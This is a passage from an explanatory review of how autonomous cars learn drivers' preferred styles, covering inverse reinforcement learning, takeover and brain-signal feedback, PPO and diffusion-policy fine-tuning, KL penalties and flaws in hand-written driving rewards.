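with the sum running over the $M$ candidates. Training picks the weights that make the recorded paths most probable, which means minimising the sum of $-\log P(\zeta)$.

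This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the driver's path as the chosen option and the candidates as the alternatives. The formula has the same form as for an evaluator who picks the most realistic of five simulated scenes, and with only two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model. It gives a true probability only if the candidates include the driver's path or one very like it.

A made-up example with three candidates and three features shows how the weights change. They start at 2 for speed, −3 for front risk and −1 for sideways acceleration.

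| Candidate | Speed | Front risk | Sideways acceleration | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close behind | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| Drop back | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| Change lane | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.48 |

The driver stays close behind, so the loss is $-\log 0.20$, or about 1.6. Each weight moves in proportion to the feature's value on the driver's path minus its probability-weighted average over the candidates. For front risk this is 0.6 − 0.31 = 0.29, so the weight rises from −3 towards zero. For sideways acceleration it is 0 − 0.24 = −0.24, so the weight falls below −1. The driver seems to mind short gaps less, and lane changes more, than the starting weights implied. Estimating how much each matters takes many more recorded choices.

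Huang and colleagues tested the method on 100 drivers, half of whom changed lanes. They used 35 pieces of each person's driving for training and 15 for testing. They measured the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the position the model predicted, using the best of its three most probable candidates.

| Model | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Personal weights for each driver | 2.07 |
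| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 |
| Standard traffic-simulation rules | 4.50 |
| Constant speed | 4.99 |

The difference between personal and shared weights is statistically significant, but the test favoured the personal weights. A vehicle takes 50 to 70 seconds to cross the recorded stretch, and Huang and colleagues took 50 five-second pieces from each crossing, so the pieces must overlap heavily. Most of the test driving therefore also appears in that driver's training data. The advantage of personal weights also shrinks from 0.61 to 0.41 metres when the model predicts the movements of surrounding traffic instead of using the recorded ones.

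The alternative paths matter as much as the one the driver took. When Huang and colleagues left out the reactions of surrounding vehicles, some feasible lane changes ended in simulated crashes because no other vehicle made room. The personal weights then fitted the training pieces slightly better, but their test error rose to 2.15 metres. The error of the shared weights rose more, to 3.17 metres.

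Also, a reward that explains how a person drives may not be enough to train a car to drive that way. Huang and colleagues used the learned reward only to score a few dozen sensible candidates. They leave open whether it would work for ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy can take any action.

### A driver who is late

A demonstration reveals a preference only if the driver could have done otherwise, had the skill to do what they wanted, and was weighing their priorities as usual. Heavy traffic, for example, can prevent a driver from leaving a long gap even if they would like one. The third condition is the hardest to check. Huang and colleagues assume that a driver's weights stay the same but admit that they may not.

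Consider a driver who keeps a two-second gap on four days out of five and a one-second gap on the fifth, when she is late. If the features don't include lateness, the best-fitting model gives the short gap a probability of 0.2 every day, so its reward is lower than the long gap's by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. A car that picks paths according to these probabilities will follow closely on random days, including days when she isn't late. A car that always picks the path with the highest reward will never follow closely, even when she is late. If the only recording comes from a day when she was late, the model will assign the short gap a higher reward.

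NGSIM recorded each driver for about a minute, between 7:50 and 8:05 in the morning, when some of them were presumably late for work. Their personal weights describe only that minute, and the recording doesn't show whether they usually drive that way. Recordings of many drives by the same person would help, as would notes on the circumstances of each drive.

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) argue in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* that methods based on demonstrations depend on carefully selected data and adapt poorly to changing preferences. They train a single policy that accepts weights for comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness while the car is driving, so a passenger who is running late could increase the weight on speed. But engineers have to write a formula for each of the four, which brings back the problem of defining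 a driving style mathematically.

### Takeovers

Many cars can already steer or control their speed under a driver's supervision, and drivers often override them. These takeovers seem like an ideal source of feedback because the driver is in the car, feels what it does, and objects at a particular moment without being asked. The driving that follows also shows what the driver did instead. TrajHF, which fine-tunes a driving model towards a style, mines takeovers for this reason.

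However, people take over for many reasons. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each comes with 20 seconds of video and vehicle data, centred on the moment the system switched off. They removed cases in which the driver was about to turn, change lane or stop at a light or sign, along with unclear cases. That left only 6,206 takeovers (38%), so an engineer who treated every takeover as a complaint would mostly be counting planned manoeuvres and unclear cases.

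The recorded time of a takeover is also unreliable, and is often later than the driver's decision. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off. The driving just after a takeover can also be a poor example to follow, because the driver may be recovering from a situation they would probably have avoided. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and calculated the time to collision, meaning the time until the two would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before.

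Takeovers contain some information about what people want. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to how people drove after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted a human would.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, try to correct for late and unnecessary takeovers. They use 11,162 takeover recordings gathered from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. For each moment, they build a set of candidate paths from the car's 32 plans, random variations on those plans, and the driver's correction shifted 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. A network scores the candidates. Its training loss includes a cross-entropy term that treats the candidate closest to the recorded path as the right answer, much as in inverse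 reinforcement learning.

The other part applies to the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path led to trouble. It is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,s^* - \tilde s}\big)$$

where $s^*$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde s$ is a kind of average score of the alternatives. This equals the Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison that the recorded path lost to a typical alternative. Ren and colleagues then retrain the driving model, replacing the recorded path before a takeover wherever a candidate scores clearly higher.

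In simulations reconstructed from real takeovers, the original model got through 70.87% of 587 scenes without a collision or other failure. A model that imitated the recorded driving got through 75.30%, and the one trained on the improved paths got through 81.60%. This is good evidence that learning from takeovers can make a car safer, but all the drivers' corrections went into one model for the whole fleet, and nobody measured whether any driver liked how it drove.

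Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, did measure this. The researchers, several of them at Porsche, used a system that controls only the car's speed, based on a map of speed limits and bends. When a driver presses a pedal, the method treats the reaction as late and too strong, so it extends the intervention backwards by up to half its length, with a maximum of three seconds of driving, and then averages the driver's speed with the system's. If the system drives a stretch of road at 70 km/h and the driver pushes it to 80, the system will drive that stretch at about 75 next time. If the driver pushes it to 80 again, the following drive will be at about 77.5.

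Forty-three people drove a 4.5-kilometre country road in a simulator whose moving platform let them feel the braking. They drove first with the ordinary system and then with the learning one.

| | Ordinary system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
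| Share of time pressing a pedal | 22.32% | 12.04% |

The pedal figures are the fairest measure of intervention because the combined figure also includes changes to the set speed, which the learning system carried over to the next drive without counting them again. The fixed order of the drives is a bigger problem, because people might have intervened less on later drives anyway as they got used to the simulator. The method also learned from accidental interventions, which drivers found irritating to undo.

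The learning system stores speeds for particular places instead of a general reward. Schwager and colleagues found earlier that drivers consistently intervene in certain bends but not in similar ones. A reward built from general features such as speed and curvature would treat those bends alike, so a correction in one would also apply to others where the driver didn't want it.

A takeover reveals a preference only if the driver disliked what the car was doing or was about to do. Leaving the car alone reveals one only if the driver was content, but the driver may have thought the fault too small to bother with or may not have been paying attention. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) instructed five students to intervene when the planned path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. An intervention could therefore have any of three reasons, and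 only the third is clearly about style.

Takeovers caused by distrust are particularly misleading evidence of how a driver likes to drive. Suppose a car approaching a stopped vehicle is set to change lanes 45 metres away from it, where its driver would. At 60 metres, the driver isn't sure the car has detected the vehicle and grabs the wheel. The recording shows a takeover followed by a lane change at 60 metres, so a system that learns from it will change lanes earlier than the driver likes. Such takeovers are probably common. In the survey *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76% of respondents said they switch the system off when they don't trust it, and 68% said they do so when driving is fun.

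A driver who comes to trust the car will stop taking over whether or not the car has learned anything, and engineers could mistake this for successful personalisation. Showing drivers the planned path, as the student experiment did, would make them less unsure of what the car is about to do. Asking them afterwards why they took over would help distinguish the other reasons for takeovers, but would make this kind of feedback less convenient to collect, and convenience was part of its appeal.

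### Brain signals

Using the driver's brain activity as feedback demands even less of the driver. Researchers can record it with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used a response called the P3, a rise in voltage about 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected happens. They recruited 32 people for a virtual-reality driving simulator and analysed data from 20, excluding the others for motion sickness or lack of engagement. The participants followed a car that braked unpredictably.

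Zhuang and colleagues divided the braking events into strong and weak responses, in roughly equal numbers, and trained a small network to predict from images of the scene which would occur. The loss was the same two-way cross-entropy as in the single-clip form of the reward model, with "strong response" in place of "preferred". The network was right 82% of the time, and once it was trained, nobody had to wear electrodes. They then subtracted its predicted probability of a strong response from the reward at every step, so the car lost points for getting into scenes likely to provoke one. They kept a hand-written reward for avoiding collisions, keeping moving and holding a suitable gap.

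For comparison, they also trained cars with a reward model based on about 2,000 choices between two-second clips, made by three people over about ten hours. The score below, out of 100, measures how much of the route the car completed, with a penalty for collisions. The figures are averages and spreads over five training runs.

| Training | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| No human data | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
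| Choices between clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-based reward clearly helped in emergency braking, but five runs with spreads this wide are too few to establish that it is better than comparisons. The scores also measure only safety and progress, and the network may have learned little more than to recognise when the car in front is dangerously close.

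To reveal a preference, the P3 response would have to be stronger when people dislike the driving, but it also grows with surprise and mental effort. A passenger who enjoys brisk overtaking might respond as strongly as one who is frightened by it. In Zhuang and colleagues' control condition, the computer handled the accelerator and brake while the participant only steered, and the response to the same kind of braking was much weaker. The signal therefore also depends heavily on having to react, which a passenger in a self-driving car does not have to do.

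## Fine-tuning a driving policy against the learned reward

A reward model can only score clips, so engineers go back to reinforcement learning to change how the car drives, using the model's score as the reward. The base policy is already competent, so the training has to change its style without harming its other abilities.

### Proximal policy optimisation

For this step, Wang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017. They had already used it to train the base policy with the hand-written reward.

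PPO trains two networks. The actor is the driving policy itself, which gives a probability for each of the five actions. The critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state, meaning the discounted total reward the car can expect from there on. The algorithm compares this with $Q(s,a)$, the total the car can expect once it has taken action $a$. The difference is the *advantage*,

$$A = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

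which is positive if the action turned out better than the critic expected and negative if it turned out worse.

In a made-up example, the car is 60 metres behind the stopped vehicle and the cautious reward model supplies the reward. The critic estimates the value of this state at 6.0. The car changes lane to the left, receives a reward of 0.8 and reaches a state with an estimated value of 7.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, $Q$ is 0.8 + 0.99 × 7.3, or about 8.0, so the advantage is about 2.0.

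Using advantages makes the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward matter less. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises $Q$ and $V$ by the same amount, and so leaves the advantage unchanged, unless the action changes how long the drive lasts.

The simplest way to use the advantage is to raise the probability of the action in proportion to it. The difficulty lies in choosing the size of the step. Small steps make training slow, and large ones can wreck a policy that was working. PPO therefore keeps track of how far the policy has moved, using the ratio

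$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that did the driving and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy as training changes it. Training maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Wang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

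In the example, suppose the policy gave the lane change to the left a probability of 0.20. The network produces a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the score of the chosen action and lowers the others, more strongly for the more probable ones. With a step size of 0.1, the probabilities change like this:

| Action | Before | After one step | After two steps |
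|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane to the left | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Change lane to the right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Keep the lane | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Speed up | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Slow down | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After the first step the ratio is just under 1.2, so the objective is not yet clipped and the second step raises the ratio to 1.45. Above 1.2 the objective stays at 1.2 × 2.0 = 2.4 however probable the lane change becomes, so its slope is zero and this moment of driving has no further effect. Clipping doesn't prevent a large step from overshooting 1.2, but real training uses much smaller steps.

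With an advantage of −2.0, training would lower the probability instead, and the objective would stop changing once the probability fell below 0.16. The minimum in the formula matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If other updates had raised the probability of this bad lane change to 0.30, the ratio would be 1.5. The objective would then be −3.0 rather than the clipped −2.4, so its gradient would still lower the probability.

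Clipping is especially useful when training reuses the same driving data many times. Wang and colleagues trained their base policy with 64 steps per round and 64 passes. These settings usually mean that the car drives for 64 steps, and training then goes over those steps 64 times before the car drives again. Without clipping, the policy could fit this very small sample far too closely.

### The lane-changing experiment

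Wang and colleagues ran their experiment in the traffic simulator SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility). The policy mainly had to decide when to change lanes. A standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, prevented rear-end collisions, and the researchers paid less attention to how the policy sped up and slowed down.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base policy twice, using the cautious evaluators' reward model to get a cautious policy and the aggressive evaluators' reward model to get an aggressive one. The states and actions stayed the same, but the reward model's output replaced the three hand-written terms. The paper doesn't specify whether that output was the probability of "preferred" or some other number from the classifier.

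The first part of the policy network uses an LSTM like the one in the reward model to turn the raw state into more useful features. During fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues adjusted only the last two layers of this part. They hoped to preserve the base policy's general driving ability while changing how it used what it had learned to recognise.

On the road with the stopped vehicle, the car first drives straight for five seconds, which gives the reward model a full sequence of states to score. At 40 km/h it covers 56 metres in that time, which leaves it 124 metres from the stopped vehicle. If it holds that speed, it comes within 40 metres of the vehicle seven and a half seconds later. A run ends after 25 seconds, or earlier if the car hits the stopped vehicle.

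The other road is 1,000 metres long and has moving traffic. The simulated human drivers go no faster than 72 km/h and never change lane, while the car is supposed to drive at 80 to 120 km/h, so it eventually has to overtake. Wang and colleagues also chose when and in which lane the other vehicles appeared, to give the car a reason to change lane and enough room to do it. The hand-written reward would have given the car a penalty of (72 − 80)/(120 − 80), or −0.2, for every step it stayed behind a vehicle moving at 72 km/h.

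The researchers ran each policy 1,000 times and recorded how far the car was from the vehicle ahead just before each lane change. They counted lane changes within 40 metres as aggressive and those farther away as cautious.

| Compared with the base policy | Stopped vehicle | Moving traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive policy: lane changes within 40 m | +49.1% | +27.4% |
| Cautious policy: lane changes beyond 40 m | +6.7% | +35.5% |

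All four changes were in the intended direction. In single runs that Wang and colleagues plotted, the aggressive policy also moved over later than the other two policies on both roads.

The size of the changes is harder to judge because the wording could mean either relative changes or percentage-point changes. If 30% of the base policy's lane changes fell within 40 metres, a relative increase of 49.1% would bring that share to 45%, so most of the aggressive policy's lane changes would still count as cautious. An increase of 49.1 percentage points would bring the share to 79%.

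The gain of 6.7% may be small because the base policy was already cautious around the stopped vehicle. If nine in ten of its lane changes were beyond 40 metres, even a perfectly cautious policy could raise that share by only 11% in relative terms.

### What the 40-metre line can test

Wang and colleagues chose 40 metres because that distance separated the choices of their cautious and aggressive evaluators. Their test therefore shows whether the evaluators' preferences carried through both rounds of training, from the labels to the reward model and from the reward model to the policy.

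This result doesn't show that the driving is good or, as Wang and colleagues describe it, "human-like". To show that, they would have had to compare the lane changes with those of real drivers, or show evaluators new clips from the fine-tuned policies and ask whether these were closer to the driving they wanted.

The same distance also leaves different amounts of time on the two roads. At 60 km/h, a car 40 metres behind a stationary vehicle would hit it in 2.4 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car 40 metres behind a vehicle doing 72 km/h would take 5.1 seconds to reach it. A lane change at 35 metres is rather late in the first case and fairly relaxed in the second, but the test counts both as aggressive.

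This is also an easy case, because a single distance separates the two tastes so well. Learned rewards are supposed to help when people can't put what they want into a formula. Here, an engineer who had looked at the labels could have added one term to the hand-written reward for the distance at which the car changes lane, and might have got much the same result. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the learned reward with one like this.

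The paper also doesn't give the number of evaluators, so each taste might belong to a large group or to one person. It gives no collision rate after fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether the aggressive policy crashed more often. And it doesn't report repeating the training, so the 1,000 runs show how a trained policy behaves but not how reliably the method produces a similar one.

### Rewarding closeness to recorded driving

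In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used recordings from real roads to fine-tune a much larger driving policy towards an aggressive style. They call their system TrajHF, and several of them work at Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker. They later retitled the paper *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The design and results below come from the first version.

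TrajHF plans a path instead of choosing one action at a time. Its base policy is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random numbers and removes noise from them in ten steps to produce a path of eight points covering the next four seconds. The network's other inputs are the front camera view, laser measurements of the surroundings and the car's recent movements. Because the random numbers differ each time, it can propose several paths for the same scene, such as following a cyclist or overtaking.

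Li and colleagues trained the base policy on up to six million samples of ordinary driving. For fine-tuning, they needed scenes that show a driver's style, which most driving doesn't. They sorted takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used these to develop ways of searching a larger set of recordings for similar situations. They used further rules to find when the driver began to act, and inspectors checked a random selection. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, 3,835 of which were used for training.

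"Human feedback" has a different meaning here than in the lane-changing study. People helped to identify recordings of the wanted style, but nobody compared clips of the policy's own driving during training, and TrajHF has no learned reward model. Its reward is the closeness of the planned path to the path the recorded driver took:

$$R = -\tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{average}} - \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{final}}$$

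The first term measures the error along the whole path, and the second measures the error at its last point. For a difference in position $d$, the penalty is $d^2/2$ when $d$ is at most 1 and $d - \tfrac{1}{2}$ when it is larger. TrajHF therefore learns from demonstrations, as behaviour cloning does, but through reinforcement learning.

TrajHF also manages without a critic. A newly made critic would need time to catch up with a policy that already drives well, and it would bring more settings to tune. Li and colleagues instead use group-relative advantages, a technique from the training of language models. The policy draws eight paths for the same scene, and the algorithm compares them with one another. The advantage of path $k$ is

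$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

In a simplified example, four paths have rewards of −0.2, −0.6, −1.0 and −1.4. Their mean is −0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.45, so their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the noise-removing steps that led to the first two paths more probable and the steps that led to the other two less probable.

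Even if all the paths in a group are poor, the best of them still gets a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so the advantages would be the same if the four rewards were a hundred times closer together. Training can therefore change the policy as much in response to a trivial difference between two overtaking paths as in response to the difference between overtaking and staying behind.

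*Drive As You Like* (2025) describes a single diffusion planner fine-tuned with group-relative advantages towards several driving strategies. A language model helps choose the strategy while the car is driving, so a passenger can change the style with an instruction, without the car having to load another planner.

Li and colleagues had only a small set of aggressive clips, and they recognised that a reward written by engineers usually captures only part of what people want. To keep the policy from losing its general ability, they made a frozen copy of the base policy and added a cloning term. Leaving aside a discount on the early noise-removing steps, training in effect maximises

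$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[A \log \pi_{\text{new}}(x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a path. The first average runs over paths drawn from the policy in training and the second over paths drawn from the frozen copy. The second term falls when the policy gives a lower probability to paths that the base policy would have produced. Its weight $\alpha$ was 0.001 in the main experiment.

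### Results for the aggressive style

Li and colleagues compared TrajHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base policy further on the aggressive clips, using its original training method. The errors below are distances from the recorded path. The average error is the mean over all the paths a policy proposes for a scene, and the smallest error is that of the closest path.

| | Base policy | Supervised fine-tuning | TrajHF |
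|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive clips: average error | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Aggressive clips: smallest error | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Aggressive clips: diversity of paths | 0.360 | 0.392 | 0.255 |
| Ordinary clips: average error | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary clips: smallest error | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Judged at least as good as the base policy | – | 65% | 75% |

The last row comes from five professional annotators. For each of 199 scenes, they saw one path from the base policy and one from a fine-tuned policy, without knowing which was which. They chose the path that better fitted the aggressive style or called it a tie.

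Ties count in favour of the fine-tuned policy, so a policy identical to the base policy would score 100%. The share of scenes in which annotators preferred the base policy is more informative. It was about 25% against TrajHF and 35% against supervised fine-tuning. This is a real advantage for TrajHF, though nobody compared the two fine-tuned policies directly.

TrajHF's absolute performance is less impressive. Li and colleagues hand-picked the 199 scenes because the base policy was clearly not aggressive enough there, yet the annotators still preferred the base policy to TrajHF in a quarter of the scenes.

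Li and colleagues used human judges because distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of style. A path that overtakes a cyclist faster or more slowly than the recorded driver has a larger error, although the style is the same. But their reward is based on the same kind of distance. If the recorded driver overtakes and is 30 metres further on after four seconds, a path that overtakes faster and ends at 45 metres is 15 metres off, while one that stays behind the cyclist and ends at 18 metres is only 12 metres off. Staying behind then earns a higher reward, even though the aim is to teach the car to overtake. A reward model trained on people's comparisons could in principle avoid this mistake.

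TrajHF also narrowed the range of paths that the policy proposes. Diversity fell by 29%, and the smallest error rose on both kinds of clip. The lower average errors are therefore weaker evidence of improvement, because paths that scatter less are closer to the recorded path on average even if their centre hasn't moved. The narrower range may also explain why TrajHF had a lower average error on ordinary clips, although it was fine-tuned on aggressive ones. TrajHF generates many candidate paths and filters out unsuitable ones, so a narrower range also leaves it fewer distinct alternatives if the favoured path is blocked.

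The reward encourages this narrowing because the policy earns nothing extra for varying its behaviour. In the earlier example, half the drivers pull out 80 metres before a stopped vehicle and half pull out 30 metres before it. If the policy only had to choose a distance, its average penalty would be 24.75 for 30 or 80 metres and 24.5 for anything from 31 to 79 metres. The reward therefore slightly favours a compromise that no driver chose, as squared error did in behaviour cloning.

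A larger weight on the cloning term counteracts the loss of diversity. Li and colleagues tried five weights and measured the results on the aggressive clips:

| Cloning weight $\alpha$ | Average error | Smallest error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.337 |
| 0.001 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.255 |
| 0.0001 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.255 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.249 |

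Based on these figures, 0.1 looks like a better choice than the 0.001 used in the main experiment. It achieves 85% of the reduction in average error and keeps the full diversity of the base policy. But the annotators judged only the policy trained with 0.001, so it is unclear whether a policy held this close to the base would have seemed aggressive enough.

Removing the term made little difference compared with a weight of 0.001, so at that weight it can't have constrained the policy much. Fine-tuning also lasted only ten passes over the data, and Li and colleagues kept the version that earned the highest reward on a separate set of clips. Both choices limit how far a policy drifts. It would have been more interesting to compare the five weights on ordinary clips, where forgetting would show.

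To support their claim that the car still drives well, Li and colleagues cite TrajHF's score of 93.95 on NavSim, a public planning benchmark. They trained the planner that earned this score without Li Auto's data, so the score reflects the planner's design and not the aggressive policy. In the abstract of the first version, they describe the score as far above those of other methods, but in that of the retitled version, they claim only performance comparable to the best.

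The aggressive policy itself needs safety testing. In one example from Li and colleagues, the base policy stays behind vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians or cyclists) while a vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The fine-tuned policy uses the opposite lane to pass them.

### Staying near the base policy

The lane-changing study used frozen layers and clipping to keep the policy near its base, while TrajHF relied mainly on a cloning term. These methods limit different things, and some limit behaviour less than they appear to.

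Freezing layers protects what the network has learned to recognise. It also leaves fewer weights to train, and several styles can share the frozen layers. But the trainable layers can still change the car's actions drastically. If training raises the raw score for changing lane by 5, the odds of that action grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.60. Also, if the frozen layers discard information that matters for a style, the trainable layers can't recover it.

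Clipping keeps training stable, but it does little to keep the policy close to the base policy, because it limits each round's change relative to the policy at the start of that round. If an action's probability grows by 20% every round, it rises from 0.01 to 0.55 in 22 rounds. Over a long training run, the policy can therefore move far from the base policy without exceeding the limit in any round.

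A penalty on the distance from the base policy works over the whole of training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on which policy comes first:

$$D(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{new}) = \sum_x \pi_{\text{base}}(x)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(x)}, \qquad D(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{base}) = \sum_x \pi_{\text{new}}(x)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

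TrajHF's cloning term amounts to a penalty on the first of these, since the term and the penalty differ only by a quantity that training can't change. Much work on language models penalises the second. Two made-up policy changes show that the choice matters a lot. One raises the probability of a manoeuvre from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the other lowers it from 0.1 to 0.0001. In both, the other manoeuvres keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

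| Change of policy | $D(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{new})$ | $D(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{base})$ |
|---|---|---|
| Takes up a manoeuvre that the base policy almost never made | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Almost gives up a manoeuvre that the base policy made one time in ten | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A cloning term is thus good at keeping old manoeuvres available, which is consistent with the diversity that TrajHF retained at a weight of 0.1. It does much less to prevent new manoeuvres, which may be the brisk overtaking that people asked for or a mistake that happens to earn a high reward.

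With a penalty on $D(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{base})$, mathematicians can write down the best possible policy directly:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the base policy overtakes with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays behind, and that overtaking earns a reward of 1 and staying behind earns 0. The best policy then overtakes with probability 0.40 if $\beta$ is 1, 0.65 if it is 0.5, and more than 0.99 if it is 0.1. If the base policy gives a path zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the path's reward.

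*Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) explains how engineers can use this formula for diffusion models. They train the network much as before, by having it remove noise from example paths, but weight each path by $e^{R/\beta}$. The paper describes the approach as promising but limited. One difficulty is that a handful of paths can dominate the training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a path with a reward of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as a path with a reward of 0.

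The right $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. When a reward model is trained with cross-entropy on comparisons, the scale reflects how consistently the evaluators chose. Two passengers with the same taste could therefore get different driving if one answered more erratically, unless engineers rescaled the rewards first. Group-relative advantages rescale the rewards automatically within each scene.

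Another option is to leave the base policy's weights unchanged. In a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, a small additional policy chooses the random numbers from which a diffusion model starts, to steer it towards conservative, neutral or aggressive driving. The base policy could still have produced every resulting path on its own, though the small policy might favour numbers that would hardly ever come up by chance.

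Engineers can also leave the base policy unchanged, draw several paths from it, and use the reward model to select the best, as Huang and colleagues did in Gen-Drive. This limits how far the driving can change. Selecting the best of eight paths makes any given path at most eight times as probable, so a path that the base policy produces once in a thousand draws will be chosen in at most eight scenes out of a thousand. If the base policy almost never overtakes, the car will therefore still rarely overtake, however much the passenger would like it to.

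## What is lost when the learned reward replaces the hand-written one

Wang and colleagues replaced their hand-written reward entirely with the reward model's output. The case for doing this rests on three premises:

- Hand-written rewards misstate what people want from a car.
- People recognise good driving when they see it.
- A reward model extends their judgement to driving that they haven't seen.

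The evidence that engineers write bad rewards is strong, but much of it concerns how they weigh safety against progress. Driving-style researchers mostly ask evaluators about something else, such as whether a lane change is too timid or too pushy.

### How hand-written rewards go wrong

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. It also proposes eight sanity checks for any reward. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing one of the other four is a warning.

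| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does a plainly better drive score higher? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| How much crash risk does the reward tolerate? | All 9 tolerated more than a drunk teenager's |
| Can the car earn reward through unwanted behaviour? | A racing car kept to the middle of the track |
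| Does the reward leave out something people care about? | Example: the passenger's experience |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repairs |
| Did engineers tune it until the car drove well? | All 8 groups that described their process did |
| Does the publication describe the whole problem? | 9 of 10 left something out |

The lane-change penalty in the 2024 study favours a particular way of driving. Knox and colleagues criticise this kind of penalty because it discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

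The second check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The 2024 study's hand-written reward does badly on a similar test. On the faster road, where the minimum speed is 80 km/h, a stationary car has a speed term of (0 − 80)/(120 − 80), or −2 per step. After six steps it has lost 12 points, more than the 10-point penalty for a collision. If the collision ends the drive, crashing at once therefore scores better than standing still that long.

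The check on risk asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked score the same when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward of a trip. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives convenient numbers. It includes 25 points for success and −10 for hitting another vehicle. Leaving out its smaller rewards for speed and progress, staying parked earns 0, so the two choices are equal at $p = 10/35$, or 0.29. Driving would score better than staying parked even if the car hit another vehicle on seven trips out of ten. Engineers can limit risk by other means than the reward, but this reward alone would not limit it much.

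Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards they could test would favour driving with 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

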